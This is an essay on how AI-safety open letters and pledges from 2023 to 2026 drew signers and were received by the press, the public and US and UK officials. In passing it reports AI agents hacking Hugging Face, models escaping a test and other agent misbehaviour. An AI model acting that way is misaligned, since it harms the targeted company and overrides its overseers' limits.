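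Members of the public differ in the same way. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a poll that FLI published with the statement. In it, 30 percent of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent thought developers should wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. FLI had to combine the two groups to say that 64 percent agreed with its position. The groups agree about what should happen now, but they would disagree if scientists announced that they had solved the safety problem.

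This ambiguity does limited harm. Scientists are not close to a consensus that superintelligence is safe, so Fry and Russell can support the same law for years before their disagreement has any practical effect. It would matter much sooner to officials writing that law, who would need to specify who decides when the conditions are met.

### How different camps received the statement

Supporters treated the range of names as the main news. The Future of Life Institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signers were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Both organisations campaign on the issue, and neither remark is evidence that the range of names persuaded anyone.

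The best sign that an unexpected endorser reached a new audience comes from Beck. He interviewed Tegmark and told his followers, "I urge you to sign this," according to The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*. He added that losing control of technology would be the end of humanity. Few AI scientists could have taken that message to Beck's audience, and fewer would have had its trust. Beck's willingness to campaign mattered more than his signature in reaching these people.

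Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from FLI, saw the statement as further evidence that concern about AI is strong among the religious right. It pointed to Moore, one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. The administration did not share this concern. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

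So the list joined the left to only the populist and religious parts of a right that was divided over AI. A Republican official who agreed with Sacks could dismiss Bannon as a member of the other faction, and might even have taken Bannon's signature as a sign that the proposal was hostile to the White House.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark about the proposed ban. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* introduces the two men as being on opposite sides of it, and Shapira, the host of *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, says their disagreement began with the statement. Supporters of superintelligence research also objected. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* accepted that the signers had good intentions but considered the ban potentially dangerous. Like most critics of the pause letter,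 these critics objected to the text and not to the list of signers.

The 2025 statement also lacked the AI company leaders who had signed in 2023. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none accepted. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he notes that Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside people who want binding limits on the companies, and he thinks the 2025 statement usefully separates the two groups. He also mentions someone at a top company who would have signed but was afraid of the effect on his career. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that the organisers still displayed comments from prominent AI figures who had not signed.

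Adding a concrete demand therefore made the list broader in politics and religion but narrower in industry, which was probably a good trade for an organiser who wanted a ban. The refusals also made the statement more informative, because readers could see that signing meant rejecting something the companies were determined to do. Readers had learned much less from the 2023 signatures about what the executives would accept.

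### Organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Five months later, the coalition that Tegmark had convened published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a much longer text backed by organisations as well as individuals. The declaration's website displays the logos of 42 groups, including an institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, along with the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies appear alongside Progressive Democrats of America. The site also lists parents' groups, consumer and democracy campaigners, and AI safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI, but none of the leading AI developers.

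An organisation can offer officials more than a famous person can. A teachers' union has members in almost every legislative district and staff who can follow a bill for months, so it resembles the coalitions in Junk's study much more than a celebrity like Prince Harry does. Endorsing a declaration may also be harder for an organisation, because its leaders have to defend the decision to members and donors. But members may never have heard of the declaration, and endorsements from 42 organisations don't show that millions of union members agree with it.

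The declaration has 33 principles, so it seems to be an exception to the rule that broad alliances produce thin texts. One likely reason is that a long text can offer something to everyone. A parents' group cares most about protecting children, an AI safety group about keeping AI under human control, and each may accept the other's principles in exchange for including its own. Legislators pass large bills in the same way.

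When a group endorses a list of principles, readers can't tell which ones it actually cares about. If Congress took up the protection of children and dropped human control of advanced AI, some endorsers might consider that a success and others a betrayal. Officials who want to know how strongly the coalition supports one principle would have to ask each organisation separately. A one-sentence statement avoids this problem because it has no separate principles to choose among.

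### What the extinction statement left out

Dan Hendrycks chose the opposite approach for the 2023 extinction statement. He told Fortune that he wanted to keep its message undiluted and was worried that "people might object to small details". The statement proposed no policies, but he hoped it would inspire people to think about which ones could reduce the risk (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

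Arithmetic supports his worry about details. Suppose each potential signer has an 80 percent chance of accepting any given claim and signs only if she accepts them all. If her opinions on different claims are independent, a text with one claim keeps 80 percent of the potential signers, a text with five keeps 33 percent, and a text with ten keeps 11 percent. People's opinions on different claims tend to be correlated, so the real losses would be smaller. But the people who drop out would be the ones furthest from the author's views, whose names would have been the most surprising.

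The short text attracted people with very different concerns. The environmental campaigner Bill McKibben told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. Meyer thought the lack of detail was also "no doubt a big draw" for the executives, since the wording let Altman sign without giving anything up, just as it let McKibben sign without a position on AI policy.

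Even the 22-word statement left room for a serious misunderstanding. Two days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI could drive humanity extinct. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought AI, like them, was dangerous enough to deserve serious effort but no reason to panic. After seeing the New York Times and the BBC report that experts were warning of extinction, he wrote, "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction'."

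A reader who counted Schneier as an expert who feared extinction was wrong, though nobody had deceived her. The sentence he signed makes it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", which implies that such a risk exists but not how large it is. People who put it at 30 percent or at one in a thousand could all sign in good faith. Schneier evidently signed even though he rejected the premise that the risk exists. He also agreed with three critics of the statement, who argued that most signers probably thought runaway AI was still a long way off and that more urgent harms deserved more weight.

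Schneier is a careful writer who makes his living by noticing flaws, so his case shows that keeping a statement short doesn't always prevent the problem. One case can't show how common the problem was among several hundred signers. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements", so he may not sign another.

### Early signers of the pause letter who disagreed with it

The pause letter was longer and more specific, but its signers didn't agree with it any more fully. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked some of them why they had signed. The pair emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signers with public email addresses and early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

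Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

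Their own worries were mostly about the present or the near future. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more convincing, and Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about countries using AI models in war. Others mentioned false information, lost jobs, or people becoming attached to chatbots. A few, including the software researcher James Koppel, shared the letter's fear for human survival. Koppel thought even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone was too high.

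They had signed because of the effect they expected the letter to have. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention, and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Baeza-Yates thought the letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories". The famous names had helped to recruit an expert who disagreed with the text, and readers would then have counted his name as further evidence for it.

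Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The interviews took place after weeks of public criticism, when some signers had reason to distance themselves from the more dramatic passages. The exact proportions are therefore unreliable. But the interviewees approved how the paper presented them, so at least several prominent signers did reject much of what they had signed.

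Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, gave the most sensible account of what a signature means. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up", and that on average he agreed. The names therefore don't show support for each paragraph, but a reader can still learn something from the list. Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, which was news in 2023.

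These interviews weaken the case for one-sentence statements a little. Hendrycks feared that people would object to small details, but Vardi objected to nearly all the details of the pause letter and signed it anyway. Struckman and Kupiec credit the letter's concrete proposal with bringing people together and starting hundreds of conversations. A specific demand may put off fewer signers than organisers fear, as long as the signers share its general direction, though they face difficulty later when reporters ask whether they really want the pause.

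### The economists' letter and the case for saying little

*We Must Act Now*, the economists' statement of July 2026, has sixteen Nobel laureates among its signers. The signers agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand and steer the change.

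The political scientist Dave Karpf called it "just about the most anodyne document imaginable". He asked which academic economist would deny that AI might improve, that this might affect the economy, or that economists should study the question. He compared it to political scientists signing a letter that asks governments to fund political science. He thought the text hardly mattered, because the urgent title and the laureates' names were enough to produce another round of news about an imminent AI revolution, which AI companies need to keep investors interested.

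Karpf offers no evidence that AI companies were behind the letter. Economists organised it, though one of them was on leave at Anthropic. He also says little about its boldest claim, the possibility of a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, which not every economist accepts. Karpf notes that several of the laureates are sceptics about AI, so by the usual reasoning about unexpected endorsers, their signatures should count for more than those of enthusiasts.

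The words "may" and "could" undo most of that advantage. An economist who gives such a transformation a 2 percent chance can sign as honestly as one who gives it 80 percent, so readers can't infer from an unexpected signature that the signer has changed his mind.

Before publishing a statement, organisers can ask who would refuse to sign it and why. The heads of the AI companies refused to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, so a signature on it distinguishes the signer from them. If organisers could not have named an economist who would object to *We Must Act Now*, a long list of economists among its signatories shows mainly that those economists were asked to sign.

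Minimal common ground is still a good basis for a statement when people doubt that its subject is respectable. The 2023 extinction statement was meant to bring private worries into the open, and for that purpose a vague sentence with many names was probably better than a precise one with few. Koppel defended the pause letter similarly, as a way to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". The argument has weakened since then. By July 2026 a laureate risked little by saying that AI might transform the economy, so an equally cautious sentence achieved less.

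A coalition can also start with a minimal statement and follow it with a specific one. People who have signed one sentence together know whom to contact when a bill appears, and they haven't yet argued over its details. This works only if someone makes the later demand. The extinction statement did not specify any policies, and when FLI proposed a prohibition two years later, the company leaders who had signed in 2023 did not sign.

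Organisers could recover some of the lost content without shortening the list. They could ask each signer of a one-sentence statement which of several policies she supports and roughly how likely she thinks the danger is, then publish the totals. Schneier could have recorded that he did not expect extinction, and Altman would have had to choose a policy or visibly leave the question blank. Some signers would skip the questions, and a few of the totals might be embarrassingly low. But an official who learned that 120 of 300 signers wanted compulsory safety tests would know much more about what the experts wanted than one who saw only their names under a sentence.

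## What followed the statements in the press, public opinion and government

Famous signers have strongly influenced how newspapers present AI statements. There is much less evidence that they changed public opinion, and officials seldom mention them by name. The share of Americans who think of AI as an extinction risk barely rose in the year that included the 2023 extinction statement, but it rose by about ten percentage points in 2026, when AI agents hacked a real company. In Congress, one researcher who quit his job seems to have caused more alarm than the thousand or so employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

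### Who gets into the headline

When the pause letter came out in March 2023, Fortune put Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak in its headline. Two months later, the magazine introduced the extinction statement as something Sam Altman had signed. In October 2025, most editors chose Prince Harry to represent the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg paired him with Geoffrey Hinton, Castanet with his wife Meghan, and Gizmodo with Steve Bannon.

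Headlines about *Pacing the Frontier* identified its signers in different ways. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) and Bloomberg's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) led with the number of signers. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) described them by their jobs, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* put their employers first. Of the headlines compared here, only Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* singled out one person, Dario Amodei, and it used his job title instead of his name.

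| Statement | Headlines that singled out individuals | Headlines that gave a number, job or employer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Fortune (Musk, Wozniak); Reuters ("Musk-backed") | None compared here |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Fortune (Altman) | DW ("Top AI executives") |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Bloomberg, Castanet and Gizmodo (Prince Harry and one other); Transformer (Meghan, Bannon, the Pope's AI adviser) | Storyboard18 ("Over 850 global leaders") |
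| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Financial Express (Anthropic's chief executive) | Stan; Metz and Ghaffary; Washenko; Gold; The Indian Express; Reuters |

*A comparison of selected headlines, not a systematic sample.*

The simplest explanation is that the 2026 list had nobody as famous as Prince Harry. But editors still had two names that readers would recognise, OpenAI and Google. The statement also came out just after OpenAI disclosed that its tools had hacked another firm, which Metz and Ghaffary mentioned in their first sentence. A list can evidently get worldwide coverage without a celebrity in a week like that, but it is harder to say whether a thousand engineers would have got as much attention in a quiet week.

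The newsletter sunshinefm suggests that an open letter needs enough recognisable names "to make a reporter open the email". That is probably true of the 2025 statement, which Prince Harry signed. The names the reporter then chooses to mention also determine what kind of story it is. Metz and Ghaffary picked out Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, so their readers saw senior people at three rival companies agreeing. The Financial Express, writing about the same list, led with Amodei and presented his signature as coming just before his rival Altman was due to meet White House officials, which made the story partly about competition.

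A few names can also change how readers see everyone else on the list. Storyboard18's *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence'* (2025) began with Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, then called the whole group "global tech leaders". The article later mentioned Prince Harry and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would not have known that the organisers had worked to recruit people from outside technology.

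Organisers know that recognition depends on the audience. One OpenAI employee, who posts online as "roon", is well known among people who follow AI closely, but few newspaper readers would recognise either that name or his real one. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his real name, but the organisers decided it would be cooler to list him as roon.

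Even reporters who treated the 2026 signers fairly misdescribed what they wanted. The employees asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but Gold wrote for CNN that they were calling for a slowdown, and Washenko wrote that they were petitioning for regulation. Thezvi had praised the organisers for separating preparation for a slowdown from a demand for one, and complained that opponents ignored the difference, but sympathetic journalists ignored it too. A carefully worded compromise can therefore help to recruit signers even if most readers never learn of it.

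### Team Human and its online creators

The Team Human pledge uses popular video makers to reach the many people who seldom read the newspapers that report these statements. The Center for AI Safety supported its launch on 3 October 2026, when creators including Lindsay Nikole and Kyle Hill published videos asking their followers to sign. The pledge begins, "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it," and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

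The creators say they are joining "a chorus of experts" and don't claim to be experts themselves. The *#TeamHuman* website points visitors to the Statement on Superintelligence and *Pacing the Frontier*. In this campaign, the scientists and company employees who sign such statements supply the evidence that the danger is real, and the creators bring it to people who would not have looked for it.

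The creators' reasons also differ from the scientists'. Nikole wrote that she signed to protect the environment and that she also worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. The channel Joseph's Machines is closer to the usual AI safety argument, citing the AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company in July. These reasons may persuade the creators' viewers more than a warning about extinction would. The final signature count will therefore combine people with quite different concerns, as the superintelligence statement's did.

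Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts subscriptions and doesn't measure how many separate people follow the creators or have signed. The five largest channels have about 165 million subscribers, more than half the advertised total, and someone who subscribes to all five is counted five times. Many subscribers are probably children or live far from Washington and Brussels, where the organisers plan to deliver the signatures.

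According to Diario TI, Team Human says it didn't pay creators to sign, but acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety has separately sponsored videos about AI safety, which creators have to label. Sponsorship is normal on YouTube, but viewers trust these creators partly because they seem independent, and a viewer who learns about the sponsorship afterwards may discount the signature as well. Mentioning the sponsorship in the same video as the signature would probably hurt the campaign less than letting a critic bring it up.

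Nobody knows yet how well the pledge has worked. The organisers could find out more than their predecessors did, because they control when each creator's video appears. If they gave every creator a separate sign-up link and released the videos in random order, they could see how many signatures each creator brings in per thousand views. They could also survey viewers and compare the answers from channels that had posted with those from channels that hadn't yet. The results would be some of the best evidence available on whether a trusted non-expert can change minds about AI.

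### Unprompted mentions of AI as an extinction risk

The longest-running measure of public awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch nonprofit whose media tests compared articles about AI. Since December 2022 it has repeated the question from those tests, asking Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction within a century. Anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" isn't enough. The participants are about 300 English-speaking adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

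The survey question doesn't mention AI, so it avoids the common problem of people agreeing with whatever a pollster suggests. But it measures whether AI comes to mind, and someone can find the risk credible without putting it in their top three. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the full series.

| Survey | Share who named AI | What had happened since the previous survey |
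|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | First survey, shortly after ChatGPT's release |
| April 2023 | 12% | Rapid spread of ChatGPT; GPT-4; pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | Extinction statement |
| December 2025 | 24% | Red lines call; Statement on Superintelligence |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% | Hugging Face hack; *We Must Act Now*; *Pacing the Frontier* |

*Shares from the Existential Risk Observatory, whose post on the last survey has no date. The final column lists some of the main events, which are not necessarily causes.*

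The third row is evidence against the idea that famous names changed public opinion. The extinction statement made headlines around the world in May 2023, yet the share of people who named AI rose by only three points between April 2023 and April 2024. With samples of 300, a difference that small could easily be chance. Awareness might have jumped in June and faded before anyone measured it, as source effects tend to do in experiments. Either way, the statement seems to have had little remaining effect by the following spring.

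The earlier rise, from 7 to 12 percent, came just after the pause letter, but ChatGPT is the more obvious cause. Millions of people had tried it by April 2023, when the letter was only a few weeks old. The first survey took place after ChatGPT's release, so the series has no pre-release figure for comparison.

The two most recent increases, of nine and ten points, are probably too large to be sampling error. The Observatory's author suggests that the latest one came from faster progress in AI capabilities, from what he calls the "rogue AI summer", and from press coverage of both. He offers this as his own impression and does not mention any of the open letters.

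The hack can't be the whole explanation. In Engagious' focus groups that August, most participants hadn't heard about it. They may have learned of it in September, when AI was in the news almost daily, or AI may have come to mind because they had seen what the newest models could do at work. But if most people missed a story about AI agents breaking into a company, even fewer are likely to have noticed a petition about it. A survey in the week between OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' letter would have helped separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the letter.

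Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, called the survey's method rough and noted that some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously. Paid online respondents probably also encounter AI more than most Americans do. Because every round had these problems, the upward trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Polls on slowing and regulating AI

Far more people support restrictions on AI than think of it unprompted as an extinction risk. Team Human's website cites a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, in which 68 percent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that 72 percent of voters thought companies should be legally responsible for harm from AI, and that Americans preferred human control to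 fast development by eight to one. The article doesn't name the pollster, and both sets of figures reached the public through campaigns that wanted this result.

The Annenberg and Future of Life Institute polls also found that nearly two thirds of Americans favour tighter limits. The slightly higher figure from Data for Progress doesn't show that support has grown, because the questions and pollsters were different.

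If about a third of people think of AI as an extinction risk and about two thirds support a pause, many supporters presumably have reasons other than extinction. The Observatory's own surveys are consistent with this, since some participants who hadn't named AI still supported a government-imposed pause. Legislators who doubt that voters care might learn more from a well-run poll than from another statement signed by experts.

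None of these polls measures how the signatories' names affected public opinion. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and after a statement's release, and also ask whether people had heard of it. Comparing people who had heard of it with the rest would still be imperfect, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't.

### The response in London and Washington in 2023

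The clearest case of a government leader using an AI statement is a speech that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave on 26 October 2023, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He quoted the extinction statement and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts, without singling anyone out. Sunak used the list as evidence that experts agreed, and its famous names were useful to him mainly because they had made that claim respectable.

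The quotation doesn't show that the statement caused the summit. Sunak had already discussed existential threats with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. In October he told the public that the risk was not one to lose sleep over and that he was in no rush to regulate. The statement proposed no laws, so he could accept it in full without committing himself to any particular one.

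The pause letter came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where Altman testified beside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, argued that the rest of the world would not pause. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order doesn't cite either statement, and the White House had begun meeting company leaders about AI before the extinction statement came out. The Decoder concluded two years later that the pause letter had not affected the industry's pace.

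### Rival lists

In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter to counter what it called "AI doom". The letter said AI was a force for good, not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch, although few of them were as distinguished in AI research as Hinton or Bengio. Three months later, Sunak quoted the extinction statement. This is one case, but it suggests that officials don't simply count names when two statements conflict.

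On 24 July 2026, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that models anyone can download are essential to American competition, cybersecurity and technological leadership. Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir supported it, according to sunshinefm, as did Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had just hacked.

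The two letters don't strictly contradict each other, since a government could encourage companies to release today's models while preparing to slow the development of much more powerful ones. Meta supported the first letter as a company, and its chief scientist signed the second. But a model is very hard to withdraw once people have downloaded it, so wide release of the most advanced models could make it harder to slow development.

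Companies backed the open-weights letter, so its critics could point to an obvious commercial interest. Sunshinefm observed that companies that benefit from open models write about freedom and competition, while companies that build closed ones write about safety, though it added that their beliefs could still be sincere. An official who sees both letters in the same week may reasonably conclude that the industry is divided, even if hardly any of the individual signers disagree with each other.

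### The White House's refusal to slow down

The White House doesn't seem to have replied publicly to *Pacing the Frontier*. In early August, just after the statement appeared, the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The review was probably on its way before most of the employees signed the statement, because President Trump had signed an order on AI security in June with a deadline of 1 August.

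Trump responded more directly to the September warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

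Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, discussed why these warnings had so little effect on Trump. His main fear is that China will build the most powerful models first. He listens to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who wants faster development and has travelled with him to Beijing, and to his former AI adviser David Sacks, who dismisses the concerns as "doomerism". AI investment, including a trillion dollars of spending on data centres, is also propping up the American economy.

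Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That may be a good objection to one country stopping alone, but the employees had asked for an international effort, so Stanley either hadn't heard the details of their request or was responding to someone else.

On 29 September Trump had lunch with Amodei, Musk, Huang and other technology leaders at the White House. He said that day that he would "never stifle" AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House also released an executive order and an agreement with the industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating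 them. Amodei had by then signed two major statements and written his essay, but neither these nor the lunch changed Trump's stated position.

The US came closest to what the employees wanted when it agreed with China, during Xi Jinping's visit the week before, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The agreement falls far short of a way to pace AI development, and Trump undercut it by asking why he would want to do anything when America was leading. None of the reports described here links the agreement to the letter.

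### Members of Congress and the company engineers

Members of Congress were much more willing to cite the warnings, though they rarely mentioned the July list. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* traced a rush of proposals that September to Coxon's resignation. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." AI researchers had testified to Congress before, and six weeks earlier more than a thousand company employees had signed a statement addressed to the US government. Silverman's remark shows how little impression that statement had made.

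Coxon was little known and had signed only his own resignation, but he had several advantages over the July signers. He gave up his job, whereas most of the employees who signed in July had their employers' support. He said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while they had written that society "may need the option to buy time". He was also one person, with a story that a politician could retell. The timing helped him too, since Congress was about to return from its summer recess and had seen several more reports of AI agents misbehaving.

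On 16 September, ten members of the House, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to pass legislation on AI oversight and security. They presented the Hugging Face attack as the turning point. Don Beyer, the Democrat who led the group, also mentioned "growing warnings from leaders and researchers at the companies developing this technology", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Those leaders and researchers presumably include the July signers, but also Coxon and Amodei.

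Another House Democrat, Ro Khanna, responded to Amodei's essay of warning by asking him whether he agreed with Coxon that AI could wipe out humanity, Alaska Native News' *‘Hit the Brakes’* reported. Amodei had signed the 2023 sentence on the risk of extinction. Khanna evidently hadn't learned what he wanted to know from that, perhaps because people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it.

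In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" had to warn Congress before it regulated them, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which went well beyond what the employees who signed July's cautious statement had requested.

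Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton that same day. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development until there were federal safety rules. The bill's main provision resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton signed, but Sanders could just as well have taken the idea from Hinton's interviews. Politicians rarely mention signatories by name. Hinton is an exception, and he has repeated his warning in public for more than three years.

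The expertise of company insiders can also be used to argue against regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with their companies. Ansari sees a long list of engineers who say that AI is moving too fast as a reason to restrain their employers, whereas Johnson would let those employers help write the rules because of what the same engineers know.
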